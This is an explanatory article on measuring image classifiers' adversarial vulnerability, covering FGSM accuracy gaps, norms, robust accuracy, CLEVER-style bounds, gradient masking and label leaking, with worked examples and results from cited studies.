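# Measuring adversarial vulnerability with FGSM accuracy gaps and CLEVER scores

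## What adversarial vulnerability is and what there is to measure

Adversarial vulnerability is a machine-learning classifier's tendency to change its prediction when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but classify an altered copy as an ostrich, even though the two look the same to a person. This is a security problem wherever someone gains from a wrong prediction, as spammers do, and it also affects how far a good test score can be trusted. Two measures that need little computation are the accuracy a classifier loses under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, and the CLEVER score, which estimates the size of the smallest change that would alter the prediction.

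Researchers had built adversarial examples against simple spam filters by 2004, according to a survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also measured how small the changes could be, partly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as 28-by-28 greyscale images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

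Harmful changes are rare among all possible changes of the same size, so random testing is a poor way to find them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to robustness. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers and a test error of 1.64% got everything wrong at an average distortion of 0.058. A plain linear classifier with a 7.4% error required 0.062, and a linear classifier constrained so heavily in training that it misread a fifth of the test digits required 0.14, so the least accurate model was the hardest to fool. These were a few small models on one easy dataset, but they are enough to show that robustness must be measured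 separately from accuracy.

### Logits, margins and gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The features of an image are its pixel intensities, while those of a table row might include age and income. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the class with the largest logit also has the highest probability and is the network's answer.

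The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of another class. If the logits are 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck", the classifier predicts "cat", with a margin of 0.5 over "dog" and 3.9 over "truck". The prediction changes when a margin falls below zero. How easily that happens depends on both the size of the margin and how fast it shrinks as the input changes. Size alone is not enough to judge safety, because multiplying every logit by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction.

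That speed comes from the gradient with respect to the input: a list with one entry per feature, each entry giving the rate at which the output changes as that feature rises. (Training a network uses gradients with respect to its weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the input moves.) Take a toy classifier with two features, whose margin is

g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.2.

At the input (0.5, 0.3) the margin is 0.5 and the gradient is (3, −4), so lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both reduce the margin. Changing each by 0.05 in those directions reduces the margin to 0.15, which leaves the answer unchanged. Changing each by 0.08 reduces it to −0.06, which flips the answer. Changes of 0.08 in the opposite directions would raise the margin to 1.06, so the direction of a change matters as much as its size. The gradient is the same everywhere in this toy example, but in a real network it varies from point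 to point, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring robustness.

FGSM and CLEVER both read gradients directly, which requires access to the model's internals. An evaluation with this access is called white-box, while in a black-box setting the evaluator can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Few real attackers know their target's internals. According to NIST, the main reason to assume they do is to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness to a fully informed attacker implies robustness to an uninformed one, but not the reverse.

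### The size of a change

"Slightly" needs a definition, and the usual one is a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of changes into a single size. Three norms are common. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change and ignores the rest. For the change (0.3, −0.4, 0):

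- ℓ1 = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7
- ℓ2 = √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.5
- ℓ∞ = 0.4

The norms give similar sizes for a change to three features, but very different sizes for a change to thousands. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting every one of them by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in ℓ∞, about 0.55 in ℓ2 and about 31 in ℓ1. A robustness figure is therefore meaningless without its norm, and a good result in one norm need not carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran a large pool of attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist such changes. The model that ranked first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under each of the other norms they tried.

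Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these norms exactly matches human judgement of similarity. A real attacker may also not care whether a change is small under these norms; a malware author, for example, only needs the program to keep working. Still, Carlini and colleagues seem right to defend the norms on the grounds that a model that cannot resist small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail in realistic conditions, although one that resists them may fail too.

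### Robust accuracy and minimum adversarial distance

Once there is a norm, there are two natural things to ask of a classifier.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every possible change of size epsilon (ε) or less, where ε is a fixed perturbation budget. When ε is zero, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

Minimum adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's answer. For the toy classifier under ℓ∞, it can be calculated exactly. A step of size s in the worst direction lowers the margin by 3s + 4s = 7s, so the margin of 0.5 reaches zero at s = 0.5/7, or about 0.071. To describe a whole model, evaluators usually report the mean or median over a test set. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CLEVER, measures the distance to any change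 in the classifier's own answer, whereas Scionis and colleagues measure the distance to a wrong answer. The two definitions agree on every input the classifier gets right, but on an input it already gets wrong, the second gives a distance of zero.

With that second convention, robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose minimum adversarial distance is greater than ε. Suppose five test inputs have distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. Ordinary accuracy is 80%, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.03 is 40%, and at 0.05 it is 20%. The mean distance is 0.03. If we plot robust accuracy against the budget, each budget gives one point on a falling curve, and the area under the whole curve equals the mean distance.

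Robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget can hide large differences between models. The common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness. If one model fails at 0.030 on every test image and another fails at 0.0001 on every image, both have a robust accuracy of zero, though the first withstands changes 300 times larger. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) uses a similar hypothetical pair to argue for reporting distance, and also measures a real pair. Two CIFAR-10 networks shared an architecture, but one had seen randomly distorted images in training. At 8/255, their robust accuracies under attack were 0% and 1.4%, while their mean ℓ∞ distances were 0.0052 and 0.0102. The second network tolerated changes about twice as large,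 but robust accuracy barely showed this difference because the usual budget was too large for both networks.

In a starker case from Scionis and colleagues, two of their 20 CIFAR-10 models scored 0.0% at 8/255, but the areas under their curves, on a common scale, were 1.3 and 13.5. The models' mean distances therefore differ about tenfold, though a leaderboard at the usual budget would list them as tied for last.

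Two models can also have the same mean distance but different robust accuracies. Suppose one model fails at a distance of 0.03 on every input, while another fails immediately on half its inputs and at 0.06 on the rest. Both have a mean distance of 0.03. At a budget of 0.02, the first has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. At a budget of 0.04, the first drops to 0% and the second stays at 50%. The mean doesn't show which inputs fail immediately, and those may be the ones that matter.

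When a real limit on the attacker sets the budget, robust accuracy at that budget is the right quantity to measure. Often there is no such limit. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2023 paper, reports finding no rigorous justification in earlier work for the customary ℓ∞ value of about 0.03, and suggests that the choice is purely empirical. The choice of budget can also change how models rank. When Scionis and colleagues ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2 at a range of budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. A claim that one model is more robust than another may therefore hold only at the budget where they were compared.

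### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

The minimum distance takes one line of arithmetic to compute for a toy model with two features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that finding it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the network grows. In practice, evaluators report a substitute, and what they can conclude depends on which substitute they use.

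A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distance. Flipping the toy classifier with a step of 0.08 proves that its minimum distance is at most 0.08. Its actual minimum distance is 0.071. A failed attack proves nothing, because a better one may succeed. For the same reason, the accuracy that survives an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look better than it is. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks that found adversarial examples for every image they tried. An attack can determine robust accuracy exactly only if it breaks every test input within the budget, in which case robust accuracy on those inputs is zero.

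An average of attack distances is an upper bound on the true mean only if the attack succeeded on every input. On a network trained to resist attacks, Siedel and colleagues found no adversarial example for 4% of the inputs, and assigned those inputs the largest distance found for any other input. This is sensible, but the true distances for those inputs could be larger, so the average is no longer a strict upper bound.

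A proof can give a lower bound, called a certificate, which guarantees that no change below a certain size alters the answer on a given input. Certificates are desirable but hard to compute. An approximate method may certify a size well below that of the smallest change that alters the answer, while an exact method takes much more computation. Each certificate also covers only the input it was computed for.

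An estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It may be very accurate on average, but on any particular input it can be too high or too low. For the toy classifier, an estimate of 0.065 would be a little cautious, while an estimate of 0.09 would dangerously overstate the classifier's robustness. Nobody could tell from the number alone which error had occurred.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced FGSM, an attack that moves every feature of an input by ε in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. Each successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues estimates a lower bound on that distance by dividing a margin by a steepness inferred from sampled gradients. Because the score is an estimate, the true distance can be smaller.

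The distinction matters most when comparing two models. Proving that model A is more robust than model B on an input requires a lower bound for A that exceeds an upper bound for B. Two upper bounds are not enough. If the best known attack on A needs a change of 0.03 and the best known attack on B needs 0.02, A may be more robust, or a smaller change may also fool A and nobody has found it yet.

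## The fast gradient sign attack and the accuracy gap

FGSM takes about as little computation as any attack that works on ordinary classifiers, because it needs only one gradient for each input. The FGSM accuracy gap is the accuracy a classifier loses under this attack.

### Deriving the attack

A loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a classifier with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and grows as that probability falls. An attacker raises the loss, which training had lowered, by adding a change η to the input, with every entry of η at most ε in absolute value. The allowed inputs form a box around x, called an ℓ∞ ball.

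Finding the highest loss in that box is hard for a neural network, so FGSM replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then for small changes

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

The attacker can't alter J(x), so only the sum matters. Each term contains one entry of η, which means the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the budget permits, so ηᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). Doing this for every feature gives

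x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The step itself ignores how large those entries are. A feature with a very shallow slope moves exactly as far as one with a steep slope, because under ℓ∞ the extra movement costs nothing. (Under ℓ2 it would cost something, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient.)

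The toy classifier has the margin 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.2, and the input is (0.5, 0.3). With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), and its gradient at this input is about (−1.13, 1.51). FGSM therefore lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which at ε = 0.08 flips the answer, as before. The straight-line approximation gives a loss of 0.685 at the new input, slightly below the true loss of 0.724. The direction is still the best one available because the loss depends only on the margin, which is linear.

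For the same reason, FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced the attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25.

With three or more classes, the step is no longer guaranteed to be the best, even for a linear model. The gradient combines the directions towards all the rival classes, so the step may not be the best one towards any single class. In a deep network, the gradient also changes as the input moves, so a sign that was right at the start of the step may be wrong before the end.

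### Why many tiny changes add up

The original argument for FGSM starts from the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image records brightness in steps of 1/255, so a classifier's output should not depend on changes smaller than that. But small changes can add up in a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. If each feature moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every movement raises the score. With n features and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn, while the ℓ∞ size of the change remains ε.

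Suppose a linear model classifies MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, and computes its margin over a rival class using one weight per pixel, each either +0.02 or −0.02. On one image, the margin is 3. An FGSM step of size ε lowers the margin by 784 × 0.02 × ε = 15.68ε, so the prediction changes once ε passes 3/15.68, or about 0.19.

If the signs are chosen at random instead, with the same step size, each pixel still shifts the margin by 0.19 × 0.02, or about 0.004, but the shifts go in both directions and mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.004 × √784 = 0.11. A total change of 3 would be about 28 standard deviations from the average, which will not happen.

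The factor of 28 is the square root of 784. When all the weights have the same size, FGSM shifts the margin of a picture with n features √n times as far as a typical random change with steps of the same size. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 features, the factor is about 55. Unequal weights make the factor smaller. This is why random noise did so little harm in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, even at sixteen times the size of the deliberate changes. It also explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with two kinds of random noise, and these networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

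The formula εmn implies that larger images are always easier to attack only if the average weight stays constant as the number of features grows, and training may well produce smaller weights when there are more pixels. In *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM at a fixed ε against networks that classify MRI scans. Two of the three networks they examined closely were more vulnerable on scans shrunk from 512 by 512 pixels to 160 by 160, although the shrunken scans have about a tenth as many features.

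Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. Designers choose components that behave linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train, so a change that damages a linear model should damage a network too. The first results fitted this well. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, a linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a type of deep network then in common use, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1. That ε applied to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with an ε on the 0-to-1 scale.

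Later work has challenged this explanation. The networks in question consist of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where the pieces begin and end. The line from an image to its FGSM example crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. This rules out the literal version of the hypothesis, in which an image and its adversarial example sit on the same linear piece. A looser version is less affected, because a line can cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ, and FGSM works as long as most of the gradient's signs stay correct along the way.

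Comparing FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD) is one way to test whether a network's loss is roughly linear over small changes to the input. PGD takes many small gradient steps within the budget, recomputing the gradient each time. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) measured how closely the two attacks' changes to a set of photographs point in the same direction. The agreement was still high at the usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. A linear approximation therefore seems fair for small changes, though this doesn't settle whether linearity explains why adversarial examples exist.

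### The accuracy gap and the choices behind it

For a chosen ε, the FGSM accuracy gap is

gap(ε) = accuracy on unchanged inputs − accuracy on the same inputs after FGSM at ε.

Evaluators call the first term the clean accuracy and report the gap in percentage points. The definition leaves enough unspecified that two evaluators can apply it to the same classifier and get very different numbers.

The most common cause is the scale of the inputs, because ε is in the same units as the features. When pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.04 is about ten grey levels out of 255, as Deem and colleagues note. When pixels run from 0 to 255, the same ε is only 0.04 of a grey level. Many image classifiers instead subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation, which for colour photographs is typically around 0.225 on the 0-to-1 scale. An ε of 0.01 applied after this step is equivalent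 to only 0.00225 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.6 of a grey level.

*Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) uses this third scale for ε in its attack on a detector of AI-generated images. At ε = 0.01, the detector's accuracy fell from 99.79% to 44.71%. The change to each pixel was too small for an 8-bit image to record, but a reader who assumed the usual 0-to-1 scale would think it was two or three grey levels.

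Mixing scales within one comparison is worse. Chowdhury (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reports accuracy gaps at ε = 0.1 for networks trained on four datasets:

- CIFAR-10: 28.87 points
- ImageNet, a large collection of photographs: 27.56 points
- Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing: 26.82 points
- MNIST: 20.35 points

The four gaps look similar. But Chowdhury scaled the greyscale images to between 0 and 1 and standardised the colour ones. If the standard deviations were near 0.225, the changes to the colour photographs were less than a quarter the size of the changes to the digits, and the colour networks are much more fragile than the list suggests. (Tables raise the same problem within a single input, since age and income have different units.)

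Clipping also changes the result. An FGSM step can push a black or white pixel outside the valid range, and most evaluators then clip it back, which cancels the change to that pixel. In the 784-weight example, suppose every pixel is pure black or pure white, as most MNIST pixels nearly are, and half of the steps point outside the range. Clipping then removes half of the shift, so the answer flips at an ε of about 0.38 instead of 0.19. Clipping is the right choice for images because image files can't store the out-of-range values, but accuracy gaps measured with clipping are not comparable to those measured without it.

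The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular class t, and its step is x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)), which lowers the loss for t. Hitting a chosen class is harder than causing any error, so success rates for the two kinds of attack should be reported separately. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care whether malicious files can pass as harmless but not whether harmless files can pass as malicious.

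The last choice is what to do with inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Suppose it is right on 500 of 1,000 inputs, and FGSM makes it misclassify 300 of those 500. Accuracy over all inputs falls from 50% to 20%, a gap of 30 points, while accuracy over the inputs it first got right falls from 100% to 40%, a gap of 60 points. The second gap is the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturns. For a classifier with 99% accuracy, the two conventions give nearly the same gap, which is probably why authors often don't state which one they use. Here the gap counts every input, as in the definition above.

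A paper can state all this briefly. *Privacy-preserving and robust mouse dynamics authentication using hybrid transformer-CNN and federated learning*, which tests a system for recognising people by how they move a mouse, covers most of it in a few sentences. The attacks are untargeted, ε applies to standardised features, and an attack succeeds only if it changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Why the clean accuracy belongs beside the gap

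A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has an accuracy gap of zero at every ε, because its output doesn't depend on the input. On ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 10% both before and after the attack. More generally, the gap can't exceed the clean accuracy, so the largest possible gap is smaller for a poor classifier than for a good one.

Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% under FGSM and model B's falls from 70% to 45%. A has the larger gap, 35 points against 25, so B would be rated more robust if the models were ranked by gap. But A is more accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack, so this test gives no reason to prefer B. The attack success rates are nearly equal, 37% for A and 36% for B, and B's smaller gap comes almost entirely from its lower starting accuracy.

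The same thing happens with real models. *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* includes FGSM results for two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 65.8%, and DeiT's from 71.1% to 60.7%. ViT-B lost almost twice as many points but was still about five points more accurate under attack. Unlike with A and B, the success rates also differ, at roughly 23% for ViT-B and 15% for DeiT. DeiT kept a larger share of its original accuracy but still finished lower because it started 14 points behind.

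Clean accuracy is especially important when judging defences, because many of them lower it. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its clean error fell slightly as well. On harder datasets, adversarial training has usually reduced clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares defended models with undefended ones of the same or similar architecture and finds that the loss is substantial. One of the strongest ImageNet models it lists classifies 78.80% of clean images correctly, and 62.12% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks stronger than FGSM, at a budget of 4/255. This gap of 16.7 points is much smaller than the drops seen in 2014, but a defence can narrow the gap partly by lowering clean accuracy.

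When one class is much more common than the others, clean accuracy and the accuracy gap can be misleading even together. If 99% of card payments are legitimate, a fraud detector that approves everything has 99% accuracy and a gap of zero. Measuring accuracy separately for each class reveals the problem, because the detector's accuracy on fraudulent payments is 0%.

### From one budget to a curve

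PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has an official FGSM tutorial that runs the attack at a list of ε values and advises keeping zero in the list, since accuracy at ε = 0 is the clean accuracy. This is good advice and takes little computation to follow. The sign of the gradient at the original input does not depend on ε, so an evaluator can compute it once and reuse it. Each further point on the curve requires one more run of the classifier.

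Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) show what such a curve looks like in *Evasion Attacks*, a small study. They trained a compact convolutional network for two passes over the 60,000 MNIST training digits and tested it on the 10,000 test digits. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and they kept every altered image within that range. They ran FGSM and PGD at the same budgets, with PGD taking 20 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point inside the box.

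| ε | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | FGSM gap (points) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 98.63 | 0.00 | 98.63 |
| 0.02 | 97.67 | 0.96 | 97.58 |
| 0.05 | 95.03 | 3.60 | 93.90 |
| 0.10 | 84.62 | 14.01 | 75.14 |
| 0.15 | 60.20 | 38.43 | 32.47 |
| 0.20 | 27.89 | 70.74 | 6.02 |
| 0.30 | 1.72 | 96.91 | 0.41 |

This network could seem fairly robust if only ε = 0.05 were reported, or highly vulnerable if only ε = 0.30 were. The whole curve shows where the damage happens, with accuracy dropping by 57 points between 0.10 and 0.20. Interpolating between the rows puts 50% FGSM accuracy at an ε of about 0.17, so roughly half the test digits have an adversarial example within that distance. PGD accuracy passes 50% at about 0.13.

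The two attacks agree closely at small budgets and again at 0.30, where the network classifies almost no inputs correctly. In between, FGSM misses many failures. At 0.15 its gap is 38 points, while PGD shows that the worst-case gap is at least 66. Even the PGD figures may understate the network's vulnerability. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.20, but a pixel that starts at the wrong end of its allowed range may need to move up to 2ε, so above ε = 0.10 the attack could not always reach the best corner of the allowed box.

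Hummel and colleagues repeated PGD at 0.15 from five random starting points, and the accuracy varied by less than 0.2 points, so the attack's randomness is negligible here. But they report results for only one trained network, and a second network with the same design might have a somewhat different curve.

Curves can also reveal a problem with the measurement. For the detector of AI-generated pictures, accuracy under FGSM rose from 44.71% at ε = 0.01 to 48.20% at 0.03 and 50.88% at 0.05. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Accuracy under FGSM can rise because the attack always moves the full distance and may step over a region where the classifier is wrong into one where it is right again. A simple correction is to count an input as broken if the attack succeeds at any tested ε up to the budget.

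The detector's accuracy on each class further explains the odd numbers. Yumlembam and colleagues tested 8,000 AI-generated and 8,000 natural images. The detector recognised 99.8% of the AI-generated images without an attack, 6.6% at ε = 0.01 and 6.5% at ε = 0.05. Between those two attack strengths, accuracy on natural images recovered from 83% to 95%. This alone raised overall accuracy and shrank the gap from 55 points to 49, even though the detector got no better at recognising AI-generated images.

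*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends reporting the full curve rather than results at a few chosen budgets. Unless a real limit on the attacker fixes ε, there is little reason to omit the curve, since it is quick to compute.

### Large gaps and small gaps

A large FGSM gap is strong evidence that a classifier is vulnerable. For every answer it overturns, the attack produces a specific altered input that anyone with the classifier can test to confirm the error. The accuracy lost to the worst changes within the budget is therefore at least as large as the gap.

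This holds only while the original label still fits the altered input. With pixels between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and misclassifying that square is not a fault in the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues defended their ε of 0.25 by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. The same ε would be much harder to defend for a photograph.

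A large gap may also overstate the danger from attackers who cannot see the model's internals. Deem and colleagues' most robust network lost about 22% of its accuracy on full-sized scans to an FGSM attack using its own gradients at ε = 0.03. On the shrunken scans, its accuracy stayed above 87% when the attack used gradients from other networks. But two other networks that resembled each other more closely were considerably more vulnerable to examples made from one another, so hiding a model's internals does not reliably protect it.

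A small gap is much weaker evidence. It shows only that one step of one length in one direction failed to change most answers. The classifier may be robust, or the gradient at the starting point may have been a poor guide to the adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) tested a compressed network that looks for malaria parasites in images of blood cells. The network kept 68% accuracy under FGSM, which at first looked like a benefit of the compression, but its accuracy was 0% under PGD.

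## When a small FGSM gap is misleading

A classifier can lose little accuracy under FGSM and still have an adversarial example close to almost every input. The usual reason is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though the adversarial examples remain. In mild cases only one-step attacks fail, which may be what happened with the compressed malaria network, but in severe cases PGD fails too. Masking can come from the shape of the loss, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, the design of a layer, or training on FGSM examples. It can also make CLEVER scores misleading, since they too rely on gradients.

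### Curvature

If the loss curves sharply, FGSM's single step can pass over a region of wrong answers and land among right ones. Suppose that moving an image s grey levels in the FGSM direction changes its margin to

m(s) = (s − 2)(s − 6)/12.

The margin starts at 1 and initially falls by two thirds per grey level, so a straight-line approximation predicts about −4.3 after eight levels. The actual margin is below zero only between two and six levels, and at eight it is back to 1. FGSM at ε = 8/255 therefore leaves the answer unchanged, although a change of 3/255 in the same direction flips it. PGD with steps of 3/255 would succeed on its first step.

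Adversarial training can produce this kind of curvature. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) plotted the loss around individual images for two adversarially trained networks, one for ImageNet and one for MNIST. The loss curved sharply very close to the images, so one-step attacks produced harmless changes. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) showed this curvature developing during the training of a CIFAR-10 network. Early on, FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did. Later, as the loss surface became sharply curved, the two attacks gave very different results.

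### Saturated outputs

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. If p is the probability given to a class, z its logit and y the correct class, then

∇ₓJ = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, summing over the other classes i.

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, every weight in this sum is close to zero. Suppose the logits are 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck", and we multiply them all by 1,000. The predictions stay the same, but the probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image and the accuracy gap is zero.

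Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 model with this problem, which Atzmon and colleagues had published. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. At ε = 0.031, an improved version of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss reduced this only to 79.67%, while a combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, close to the lower figure. PGD with the cross-entropy loss failed because almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so taking more steps wouldn't help. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD gave a much more accurate result.

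Another remedy is to reduce the margin directly, as Carlini and Wagner did. The margin is computed from the logits, before softmax, so its gradient does not shrink toward zero just because the prediction is confident.

### Layers that block or randomise the gradient

Some defences process the input in a way that leaves no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of four brightness levels before classifying the image. The rounded values are constant except where they jump between levels, so the gradient with respect to the original pixels is zero almost everywhere. Decision trees have no useful gradient either.

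Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from how someone designed the defence. They describe three kinds and a way around each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because of a step such as rounding. The attacker runs the classifier normally, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the troublesome step. If the step barely changes the image, the attacker can simply ignore it when computing the gradient.
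- Stochastic gradients come from a defence that changes the input or the network at random. A single gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly runs a network to clean up the image. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole loop.

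Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely, leaving accuracy between 0% and 9%, and one partially, leaving accuracy at 55% on MNIST.

Many of these defences had appeared to withstand iterative attacks, so replacing FGSM with PGD would not have been enough to expose them. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One, which trained on PGD examples, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the other kept 15% at about half that ε.

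### Label leaking

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image contains information about that label. A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to classify the images using that information. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) discovered this effect and named it label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*.

They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet. In each training batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions made using the network's current weights. They drew a fresh ε for each image, up to 16 grey levels, because networks trained at one ε became robust only to that ε. For comparison, they trained another network using a targeted one-step attack, which moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely, without using the correct label. After 150,000 training steps, they tested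 each network against the attack it had trained on, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean accuracy (%) | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

The FGSM-trained network did better on attacked images than on clean ones, with an accuracy gap of −12.1 points at 8/255. It had misclassified 23.4% of the clean images, so the attack must have corrected more than half of its mistakes.

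The leak disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label. It also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues recommend against testing with FGSM in its usual form, and suggest using the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. This prevents the attack from correcting the network's mistakes, but the attack stays the same on every image the network already classifies correctly, because the two labels match. The least-likely-class attack avoids this problem.

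A rival explanation is that label leaking comes partly from the curvature of the loss, and the network need not have learned to recognise a pattern. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct labels. Its measurements of gradient correlation were slightly negative at some small budgets, which would mean that a step in the attack's direction lowered the loss instead of raising it.

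Avoiding the leak does not make a network robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on least-likely-class examples, and it kept 74.0% accuracy against that attack at 4/255. When they repeated the attack in small steps, accuracy fell to 7.5%, barely above the 5.5% of a network with no adversarial training.

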